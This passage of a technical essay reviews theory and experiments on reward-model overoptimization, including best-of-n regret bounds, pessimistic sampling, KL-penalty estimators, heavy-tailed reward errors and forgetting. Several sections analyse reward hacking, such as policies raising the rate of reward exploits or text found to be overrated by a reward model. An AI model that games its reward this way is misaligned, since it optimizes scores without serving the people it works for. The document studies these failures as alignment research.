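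Huang and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. In their framework, an algorithm may sample responses from a fixed language model, get their probabilities, and score them with an imperfect reward model, on a scale from zero to some maximum. They measure the algorithm by its *regret*, how far its average true reward falls below that of some better model.

Their first result is that every algorithm, whatever its computing budget, has a regret of at least ¼ √(C ε²) in some cases, where C is the coverage coefficient of the better model. Suppose the language model solves a problem 5% of the time, and the better model gives only those correct answers, in the same relative proportions. Then C is 20. With a typical reward error ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about 0.11. More sampling can't lower this limit, because the reward model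 doesn't contain the missing information.

For best-of-n, they prove that regret is at most, up to constant factors,

R C log(R/ε) / n + √(n ε²)

where R is the maximum reward. The first term is the risk that none of the n draws is good enough, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the risk of picking a response for its error, and it grows. It comes from the same cap that gives best-of-n its cost bound.

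The best compromise leaves a regret that scales with ε^(2/3), while the lower limit scales with ε. At ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, a tenfold difference before constants. Huang and colleagues show that in some cases no choice of n avoids this gap. This happens because n determines both how widely to search and how far to trust the reward model, and a value that suits one may not suit the other.

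However, a well-chosen n gets close to the lower limit if every response is at most a moderate number of times as likely under the better model as under the reference model. This includes tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as the 5% example, where the better model makes every correct answer exactly 20 times as likely.

### Separating search from caution

Huang and colleagues also designed an algorithm, *InferenceTimePessimism*, in which N controls only how many responses to draw and β controls the caution. The algorithm targets the distribution that maximizes the average reward-model score minus β times the *chi-squared divergence* from the reference model. This divergence is half of C(π) − 1. Because ε√C is never more than βC/2 + ε²/(2β), the objective is a lower bound on the worst-case reward, apart from a constant, and in that sense the penalty is pessimistic.

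The resulting distribution is ρ(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The KL penalty multiplies each probability by an exponential function of the reward, whereas the chi-squared penalty uses a straight-line function. In the earlier example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β at 0.1, the KL optimum gives C more than 99.9%. The chi-squared optimum gives C 58% and B 42%, so a small advantage in score isn't enough to give one response all the probability.

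The algorithm reaches this target without any training:

1. Draw N responses, score them, and compute the λ at which the multipliers average one.
2. Draw a new batch and go through it one response at a time.
3. Accept each response with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and return the first one accepted.
4. If the whole batch fails, return one extra draw.

Because the multipliers grow only linearly, roughly R/β draws are needed. The KL optimum needs about e^(R/β) draws, which is 22,000 when R/β is 10. Huang and colleagues prove that their algorithm matches the lower limit up to constants when β is set well, and that for any fixed β the guarantee holds however large N gets.

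They tested InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini as the language model and four reward models. With the weakest reward model, OASST, best-of-n with 8,192 samples was 5.6% less accurate than taking a single response, while InferenceTimePessimism was 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest, best-of-n gained 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. As the number of samples grew with OASST, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell, while accuracy under InferenceTimePessimism rose until it levelled off.

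This comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm, since the team chose the best β for it but held n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They acknowledge that many of the differences across their tasks aren't statistically significant. They suspect this is because maths answers are either right or wrong, the exceptional case where a well-tuned best-of-n should do nearly as well. So the experiments confirm that a large n is dangerous with a poor reward model, but don't test the more surprising claim that even the best n can fall short.

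Here theory produced the method and could then also explain the older habit of keeping n small. That habit is a crude form of pessimism, and the post hoc explanation is useful because it shows what makes the habit crude.

### When the goal is to win comparisons

A year later, Sriraman and Block (2026) reached a different conclusion about best-of-n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, they proved that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Block also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Both proofs are correct, but the new one measures success differently, by win rate against the reference model, as judged by the true standard.

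They argue that win rate is a more natural measure when comparisons are the only evidence about quality. In that case, it isn't clear that the true reward has a size and not just an order. They also object to measuring a reward model by its squared error, because doubling every score changes the error but not which response best-of-n returns. Instead they use the *pairwise error*, which is roughly how often the reward model gets the order of two reference responses wrong.

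Win rate and average reward can rank the same two systems differently. Suppose that 99% of the time, system 1 returns a response worth 1.0 that beats 95% of the reference model's responses, and 1% of the time it returns a disastrous response worth −50. System 2 always returns a response worth 0.9 that beats 90% of the reference model's responses. System 1 has the higher win rate, 94% against 90%, but its average reward is only 0.49 against 0.9. The disastrous response barely lowers the win rate because it counts as a single loss, however bad it is. The examples that Huang and colleagues used to prove best-of-n inferior also rely on rare responses with a lot of reward at stake, which hardly affect the win rate.

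Whether best-of-n is suboptimal therefore depends on what the method is for. That matters for judging retrofits, because a theorist who wants to vindicate a popular heuristic can look for an objective under which it comes out best. Sriraman and Block give reasons for using win rate that don't depend on best-of-n coming out best, and developers do commonly evaluate chat models that way. But their result offers no reassurance about rare, serious harm, which win rate doesn't capture.

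Best-of-n remains open to reward hacking at large n even when the objective changes to win rate, because the bound on regret contains a term that grows with n times the pairwise error. The bound is also loose. With a pairwise error of 5%, that term reaches 1 at n = 20, and since a win rate can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing from n = 20 on. Developers often use best-of-n successfully with n well above 20.

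To remove the danger, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M, where M is fixed. As N grows, this approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M. They arrive at this method by subtracting from the reward a penalty for any probability that exceeds M times the reference model's. The penalty is so steep that exceeding this cap never improves the total, and Taylor had already shown that the quantilizer gets the most reward under such a cap. They cite no work on quantilizers, so they seem to have rediscovered a forgotten theory, although a missing citation can't prove that they worked independently.

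They also prove that the chi-squared method can have a far lower win rate than theirs. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant wherever people don't need a guarantee for large N.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

InferenceTimePessimism limits the whole distribution and treats all unlikely, high-scoring responses alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) calls this too conservative and returns to the lower confidence bound. Its method penalizes each response separately, according to how unfamiliar the response is to the reward model.

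To measure unfamiliarity, the team trained a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response. They trained it only on typical responses from the language model, so it should do badly on unusual ones. The penalty is its squared prediction error times a weight. This reverses a technique for exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus for situations that it predicts badly.

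The team trained the predictor on GSM8K problems alone and tested it there, on the harder MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, which is mostly not mathematical. The language model was a 3-billion-parameter Llama and the reward model was again OASST. With n at 512, accuracy in per cent was:

| | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
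| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the combination also beat the reward model's best result at any n, which was 79.3%. InferenceTimePessimism usually did less well against a well-tuned best-of-n, though the two teams used different language models.

The last column doesn't fit the pessimistic explanation well. A pessimist uses the reward estimate and allows for its errors, but on the two harder sets the best policy was to ignore the reward model's score and return the most familiar-looking response. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model failing on problems far harder than those it was trained on. This is plausible, but it means the method succeeded there by recognizing typical text.

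Two of their examples suggest that the predictor may have learned to recognize the required format, so some of the gain may come from selecting responses that follow it. On one problem, a long, wrong solution lacked the answer line that the prompt required. OASST ranked it first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th to first.

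Other results fit the theory better. When the predictor had to match a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's own features, peak accuracy on GSM8K never rose above that of the reward model alone. So the penalty depends on which responses are unfamiliar to the reward model, as expected if it tracks the reward model's errors. But nobody calibrated it against those errors. A lower confidence bound must subtract at least as much as the error, and the penalty is a distance between internal representations, which isn't measured in units of reward. The paper's proof that the method beats best-of-n covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards and fairly strong conditions.

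The penalty can catch some responses that an ensemble would miss, because it doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models. If response C is strange as well as overrated, the predictor will probably flag it even though all four reward models score it highly. But if the language model routinely pads its answers, C won't be unusual enough for the predictor to flag.

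## Checking whether real training meets the theory's assumptions

The proofs about the KL penalty describe idealized training. To find out whether they also describe a real run, an evaluator can list every assumption the proof uses, state how each could be measured in a trained system, and record whether anyone has measured it. The record should include the size of the model and the kind of reward, because a result from a small model with an exactly known reward may not carry over. The method's success can't substitute for a missing measurement, since the method may succeed for some other reason.

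Four assumptions matter most for the KL penalty:

| Assumption | Claim that depends on it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training reaches the optimum | Equivalence | Compare the model's penalized reward with the best possible value |
| The penalty produces the benefit | Explanatory | Train with and without it, and compare true quality at equal divergence |
| A small divergence limits harm | Guarantee | Sample the reward model's errors and study the extremes |
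| The code optimizes the stated objective | Equivalence | Compare the code's average update with the exact one on a tiny problem |

### Reaching the optimum

The identity from the derivation, J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), lets us measure how far a trained model is from the optimal distribution π*. We estimate Z by averaging e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and J from the trained model's responses. Subtracting J from β log Z and dividing by β gives an estimate of KL(π‖π*).

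In the three-response example with β at 1, suppose training stops early, when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The average reward is 0.57 and the penalty is 0.06, so J is 0.51, against a maximum of 0.56. The remaining divergence from the posterior is only 0.05 nats, but the model still gives A 55% of the time instead of the posterior's 40%.

Ziegler and colleagues made a similar comparison with their known reward, using a model of 124 million parameters. They found a gap after two million continuations, and longer training largely closed it. Their main experiments used a model six times larger and also stopped at two million continuations, so the models that people judged may not have reached their optimum either.

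At a divergence of K nats, this kind of check needs roughly e^K samples, because the responses that dominate the average are so rare. That is about 22,000 samples at 10 nats and nearly 500 million at 20. Ziegler and colleagues could not feasibly compute the estimate at their larger divergences, where their models' reward kept rising.

Gao and colleagues provide indirect evidence from larger models. A model at the optimum has the highest reward-model score possible at its divergence. But best-of-n sampling scored higher than their trained models at the same divergence, and achieved the same improvement with far less divergence. Most of these runs had no penalty, so their training objective wasn't the one that π* maximizes. Adding the penalty raised the reward-model score at a given divergence, as the theory predicts, though best-of-n still appears to score higher in the plots.

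Another check takes less work but assumes that the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β) then raises the average score by σ²/β, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). The largest possible gain at divergence K is therefore σ√(2K), or about 3.5 points at 6 nats when σ is 1. A run that gains much less has not reached the optimum. This result also explains why reward would grow with the square root of the divergence, at least in runs that get close to π*, which fills a gap Korbak and colleagues had acknowledged.

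Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the amount of preference data sets a second limit. In their model the true reward is normally distributed, and the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry information only about the responses that appear in them, at most 2M in all, and only about 2pM of those are relevant. With 300,000 comparisons and p at one in a thousand, the data can support about 6.4 nats. Beyond that point more divergence doesn't raise the limit, and doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats.

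Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But they optimized with best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the reference model's responses according to their scores. The results show roughly what gain is possible at each divergence, but not whether reinforcement learning achieves it.

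### Whether the penalty does the work

Gao and colleagues compared runs with and without the penalty as part of a broader study of overoptimization. They found simple formulas for the gold score. If d is the square root of the divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, then

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The team found the formulas by trying several, so the good fit alone is weak evidence for them. But they fitted the best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 before testing it at 60,000, and it still fit.

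Overoptimization was less severe with larger reward models, and also with more data once there were about 2,000 comparisons. Making the language model larger had surprisingly little effect, since models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence.

The penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping would have. It raised the proxy score at each divergence but not the gold score, so the extra proxy score was all error.

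The unpenalized runs were still restrained, because they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the model. This also slows drift from the original model. Gao and colleagues report that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and that they don't know why. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the study, has also written that well-tuned PPO can work without the penalty.

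The study makes some use of the Bayesian reading. If the original model is a prior, a larger one may be a better prior, which could explain why size had so little effect on overoptimization. These runs had no penalty, so Gao and colleagues justify applying the Bayesian reading by the equivalence they had observed between the penalty and early stopping. This justification is weak because two models can have the same gold score and the same divergence from the reference model and still give quite different responses. To support the argument, someone would have to measure the divergence between a stopped model and a penalized one.

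Overoptimization also occurs in methods that build the penalty into their loss, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The exact shape is less certain, because a quadratic in d fit about as well.

More recent evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right. A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model. GRPO includes a KL penalty, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites two 2025 papers that recommend dropping it as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the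 penalty to speed up improvement, and the training recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model.

Lambert gives several reasons why this may be safe. A program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a reward model. Reinforcement learning also tends to find solutions close to the original model even without a penalty, because it trains on the model's own responses.

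He adds that developers of tool-using agents now worry about a different kind of drift, between the version of the model that generates a response and the version that learns from it. In his own team's project, instabilities grew when a task took more than ten turns and were absent below five. Newer recipes therefore limit this mismatch rather than the distance from the original model. Some training code still includes the penalty, such as Open Instruct, a public training library for which Lambert lists a small fixed β of 0.05.

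*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* defends the penalty on different grounds. When answers are either right or wrong, a small penalty keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as in the reference model, as in the cat images example. This is useful for getting varied solutions but hardly matters to someone who needs only one correct answer.

These recipes show that the penalty isn't necessary for good results on tasks that a program can check. They are much weaker evidence about chat models trained on learned rewards. Gao and colleagues' result is more relevant to those models, but it comes from a single synthetic set-up that they thought was sensitive to its settings.

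### Small divergence and heavy-tailed error

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change. Suppose the reference model exploits a flaw in the reward once in 10,000 responses. A divergence of 0.01 nats lets that rate rise to about 0.4%, and a divergence of 6 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues chose for descriptive text, lets it rise to about 72%. Exploits are guaranteed to stay rare only if they are rare in the reference model and the divergence is small.

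Keeping the divergence tiny may not be enough when some errors are extremely large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger.

Suppose all responses are equally good, and the reward model overrates a response by more than t points with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. An error above 100 then occurs once in a million responses. Now take a model that gives responses with errors above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. The average error above t is 1.5t, so these responses add 15 points to the average reward, whatever t is:

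| t | Share of responses with errors above t | Divergence (nats) | Gain in average reward | Largest possible gain if errors were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 14.8 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15.0 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15.0 | 0.02 |

The last column assumes normal errors with the same standard deviation, 0.87, so a small divergence permits only a small gain. With heavy-tailed errors, the gain stays at 15 points while the divergence shrinks towards zero, and the responses never improve. Replacing 10/t with 100/t would raise the gain to about 150 points for large t, and the divergence would still shrink towards zero.

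The Bayesian reading also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed, because the average of e^(r/β) is then infinite for every β, so Z is infinite and no posterior exists. A real model with a length limit has only finitely many responses, which makes Z finite, but a few very high scores could still dominate Z.

In Kwa and colleagues' theorem, the resulting model is no better than the reference model, but not much worse. They assume that true quality is light-tailed, and a tiny divergence can't move the average of a light-tailed quantity very far. If the harm itself were heavy-tailed, the same construction could make expected harm grow enormously while the divergence stayed tiny.

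They also proved that if error and true quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal model's quality rises without limit as β falls. Independence is the doubtful assumption. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large errors in both directions on average ones. Its errors are light-tailed and cancel out at every level of quality, but the very highest scores go almost entirely to average responses that it overrates, so strong optimization selects those.

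To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that one plot of Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

They then searched for text that Starling would overrate. The best text they found scored 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, but the Llama model would almost never write it. Using it for 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

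This is reassuring about those two models, but a sample of 30,000 is too small to reveal much about events that happen once in a million, and the team measured scores, not errors. Light-tailed scores also don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and quality were not independent, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

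Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed problem, and rewards of 0 and 1 are already capped. But a cap can create a new error if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. Rewards of 0 and 1 still allow frequent small exploits, because an exploit only needs to earn a 1.

### Code that optimizes something else

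A program can't sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the divergence from samples. The simplest estimate for a sampled response y is k1 = −log s, where s = ρ(y)/π(y). A popular alternative, k3 = s − 1 − log s, has the same average and usually less noise.

Training requires calculating how the divergence changes when the model changes. Changing the model alters both the estimate for each response and how often each response appears. If a programmer puts the estimate in the loss and lets the software differentiate it, the result leaves out the change in frequencies. Tang and Munos (2025) analyze the effects of this omission in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

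With k1, the average gradient is zero. If there are two possible responses, with probabilities p and 1 − p, their log probabilities change at rates of 1/p and −1/(1 − p) as p rises. Weighting each rate by the probability of its response gives 1 and −1, which cancel. A penalty coded this way adds noise to training without keeping the model close to the reference model.

With k3, the average gradient is that of KL(ρ‖π), whereas the intended penalty is KL(π‖ρ). In the three-response example, the optimal model would give C 44% of the time, about twice as often as the Bayesian posterior. Training matches the theory even less closely for multi-token text, because the usual code also ignores how early tokens affect later ones.

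A cruder estimate, k2, is half the square of log s. It gets the size of the divergence slightly wrong, but its average gradient is correct for a single choice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) confirms this and proposes combining the value of k3 with the gradient of k2.

Tang and Munos list the published pseudocode for GRPO and the libraries TRL and Open Instruct as places where these problems may occur. Ziegler and colleagues' published formula instead puts the log ratio in the reward, where k1 has the correct average gradient. So the Bayesian reading fits their 2019 penalty better than it fits the penalty in many newer programs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* states that GRPO "optimizes precisely the KL-controlled objective", which is true of the written formula but not of the usual code.

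Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, first compared the estimates on short binary sequences, where they could calculate the exact gradient. They then trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems:

| Estimate | Where the code puts it | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Wrong (zero) | Unstable |
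| k3 | Reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

The models trained with the correct gradient did better on maths and on science questions outside the training data. But the version in the last row, which is common in GRPO, trained stably even though its gradient was wrong. When the training responses came from an older version of the model, none of the four gradients was correct, but Shah and colleagues found that a penalty could still help stabilize training.

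An earlier study had already shown how misleading a method's official description can be. PPO was a successor to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and people usually credited its success to *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO code also contained nine smaller details, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They tested the algorithms with and without these details on simulated robots, with the following average rewards:

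| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with the details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, giving TRPO the same details closed 423 points of PPO's 470-point lead. On Walker2d it made up about half the gap, and on Humanoid it put TRPO ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the study found that PPO without clipping performs indistinguishably from the full algorithm. This is fair for Humanoid but too strong for Walker2d, where PPO without clipping did clearly worse.

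Clipping also failed to keep the probability ratios within the limit, which they regularly exceeded. The divergence between successive models stayed small anyway, and how it changed over a run depended partly on implementation details. These were small networks controlling robots, so the numbers don't transfer to language models. But the finding complicates Hilton's remark, because the restraint that a "well-tuned" PPO provides may come from implementation details that no formal account of PPO mentions.

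### What a failed assumption refutes

Labelers preferred the summaries produced by penalized training, and they would still prefer them if every assumption above were false. A failed assumption usually counts against a claim about the method, and different assumptions support different claims. If a run stops early, π* is still the target of the penalized objective, but the model that developers release is not the posterior. If early stopping works as well as the penalty, there is no reason to credit the penalty in particular with protecting against a bad reward model. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the guarantee fails for every choice of β.

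The theory's conclusion may also be true for a reason outside the theory. Lambert notes that models trained without a penalty often stay near the original model. In that case, developers can't use the derivation to predict when models will move away from the original.

Faulty code can also make a sound theory look wrong. A team that puts k1 in the loss and compares runs with and without it will probably conclude that the KL penalty is useless, although they never applied one. Negative results about the penalty therefore need the same code check as positive ones.

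Some people use the method because of the formal claim, as Hubinger and colleagues do in their plan for conditioned predictors. They lose that reason if training stops far from π* or the code optimizes for a different distribution.

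## Checking whether the theory rules anything out

A method's success supports a theory only if the theory made that success more likely than it would otherwise have been. Suppose two theorists predict the value of β at which the KL penalty works best. One gives an 80% chance to values between 0.5 and 2. The other spreads the chance evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 10, which gives the same range 15%. If the best value turns out to be 1.2, the result favours the first theorist by about five to one. The second prediction was so broad that its success gives little support to the theory behind it, and a theory that accepts whatever value the experiments produce gets no support at all.

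Three questions help to identify theories of this last kind:

1. Does the theory fix a number that practitioners tune?
2. Would it equally justify a rival method that fails?
3. How many incompatible theories fit the same method?

### A number that practitioners tune

*Agentic Monte Carlo* proves the Bayesian equivalence for every positive value of β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* interprets β as the strength of the evidence, with a weaker penalty meaning stronger evidence, but this interpretation doesn't determine β's value. A theorist could conclude that the evidence had been strong if a project did best with β at 0.001, or weak if it did best with β at 10. The success of a penalized run therefore can't support this version of the theory.

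The stricter version, in which the reward is the log probability of a definite event, requires β to be 1, so it could turn out to be wrong. A theory can also be testable without specifying a value for β, for instance if it implies that β should rise as the reward model gets worse.

### A rival that fails

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a different Bayesian account of a KL penalty, for training a model to imitate given text. Its prior is a distribution over models, whereas Korbak and colleagues use one over responses. A model's prior probability is proportional to e^(−β KL), so models closer to the original have a higher prior probability, and training is a search for the most probable model given the data. The paper offers this as a reason why the penalty prevents *forgetting*, the loss of old skills as a model learns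 new ones.

The same construction turns almost any penalty into a prior. You could penalize a model for using the letter e, then negate the penalty, exponentiate it and rescale to get a prior. The derivation therefore applies even when a penalty doesn't work. For example, *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added the KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on financial and scientific questions. Weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones could slow the new learning without restoring the old skills. The Bayesian derivation is as valid for these runs as for successful ones, so it can't explain why the penalty works when it does.

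A theory may also fit either of two opposite results. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(π*‖π), the opposite direction from training with the KL penalty. Because the penalized objective can leave out some of the target's good responses, researchers generally expected reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Retaining by Doing*. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, its accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points with supervised fine-tuning and did not fall with reinforcement learning.

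Chen and colleagues simulated simple distributions to reconcile this with the theory. Supervised training caused slightly less forgetting when the model had a single peak, but reinforcement learning caused less when the model had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. The theory can therefore fit either result, depending on how many peaks one assumes. They had better evidence from tracing reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own current responses. When they regenerated the supervised data from the model at the start of each pass, most of the forgetting disappeared.

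### Five readings of the KL penalty

At least five theories fit the KL penalty, and they lead to different recommendations:

| Reading | Setting of β | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian update | Whatever the meaning of the reward requires, such as 1 for a log probability | The model before any reward-based training, kept throughout |
| Entropy bonus | High enough to keep the model exploring, then lower | None in particular, since a uniform distribution would do |
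| Trust region | Adjusted during training to keep each update small | The version that generated the latest responses |
| Protection against forgetting | As low as the old skills allow, and zero if they survive anyway | The model whose skills are worth keeping, compared on prompts that need them |
| Limit on reward-model error | Higher for a worse reward model, and zero for a perfect one | The model whose responses the labelers compared |

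The entropy reading works because the divergence from a uniform distribution over N responses is log N minus the entropy, so penalizing the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. A trust region limits how far a single update can move the model, because the responses that guided the update came from the previous version of the model. Lambert writes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that an early variant of PPO did this with a KL penalty, doubling or halving β to keep the divergence near a target.

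One penalty can serve several of these purposes at once, so the readings conflict only where their recommendations differ. Under all five, we should expect better text with the penalty than without it. That improvement was the main evidence for the penalty when developers adopted it, but it hardly helps us choose between the readings.

Replacing the reference model partway through training would distinguish the Bayesian reading from the trust-region reading. Lambert notes in *Regularization* that the reference is sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A recent checkpoint is the natural reference for a trust region. On the Bayesian reading, each replacement counts the same evidence again, so four stages with β at 1 have the same optimum as a single stage with β at 1/4. To count the evidence only once across four stages, a Bayesian would have to set β at 4 in each.

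If the reward were perfect, the Bayesian reading would still call for the penalty, but a penalty that only guards against reward-model error would be unnecessary. Training recipes that drop the penalty when a program can check the answers fit the error reading better, although their developers mostly wanted correct answers and had little reason to care about variety.

Using a uniform distribution as the reference would test the entropy reading. Few people would expect this to produce fluent text, because a uniform distribution favours random strings of tokens. Entropy is therefore probably at most part of the explanation.

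The prior over models in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* leads to another recommendation. In Bayes' rule, the data term grows with the number of examples but the prior doesn't, so ten times as much data should reduce the penalty's weight, relative to the average loss per example, to a tenth. On Korbak and colleagues' reading, β doesn't depend on the number of training prompts, so calling the penalty "Bayesian" doesn't determine whether its weight should shrink as the data grows.

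### Does the penalty prevent forgetting?

Researchers have tested the forgetting interpretation more directly than most of the others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened old ones, while reinforcement learning left the old ones almost intact.

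To find out what governs forgetting, they turned to a small network that had learned to recognize digits and items of clothing. They trained it further on telling odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based only on the network's divergence from its original version, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models the figure was 71%. (Lambert quotes the 96% without mentioning that it comes from the small network.)

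They also worked out which labels would solve the digit task with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers deliberately reduced the divergence and forgetting fell.

But Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in any of their reinforcement-learning runs, and the models still stayed fairly close to the originals. If the penalty is meant to prevent forgetting, then the right β for their experiments was zero. Their result also gives a slight reason to change the penalty's direction, since KL(ρ‖π) predicted forgetting a little better than the usual KL(π‖ρ), which explained 93% of the variation.

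*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found a similar pattern in fine-tuning without a penalty. Models became less safe and less helpful as they diverged from their starting point, and larger models lost less. But Chen and colleagues report that divergence and forgetting were not always linked in their experiments.

Two teams compared runs with and without the penalty. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.05 and to zero and found about the same balance of learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow precise instructions. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) describes training a model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. The model's final average accuracy was 60.0% with the penalty, 59.5% without it, and 54.0% with supervised fine-tuning.

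That half-point difference understates the penalty's effect. Without the penalty, training became unstable on the later tasks, and the team had to restart from earlier checkpoints until the runs converged. On a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in an image, the unpenalized model's score fell from 86.6 to 74.2 when it reasoned step by step, while the penalized model's rose to 88.5. The unpenalized model improved by 5.4 points when it answered directly. The instability fits the trust-region reading better than the forgetting reading, though the drop in the step-by-step score may be real forgetting.

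Both teams used GRPO, whose usual code computes the penalty's gradient incorrectly, so they may not have tested the penalty in the formula. With that reservation, a model seems to keep its old skills better when training leaves it close to the original, but it often stays close without the penalty.

### An earlier case: dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units, often half of them, at each step. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012 to stop units from depending too much on one another, and saw it as a way to average many networks with little computation. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued that dropout approximates Bayesian inference over the network's weights. On their account, one can leave dropout on after training, run the network many times on the same input, and use the spread of its answers as a measure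 of its uncertainty.

In the same year, Ian Osband objected that this spread need not shrink as the data grow, whereas the spread of a Bayesian posterior normally would. Imagine a network with a single weight w that predicts w, except that dropout changes the prediction to 0 half the time. If the observations average 10, the squared error is lowest at w = 10. The network then outputs 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so the standard deviation is 5 no matter how many observations there are.

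The reply was that the dropout rate is part of the approximation and has to be fitted too. In 2017, Gal, Jiri Hron and Alex Kendall published a version of dropout that learns its own rate. As the number of observations grows, the penalty for fitting the data badly grows too, but the term that favours a high rate doesn't, so the learned rate falls and the spread narrows.

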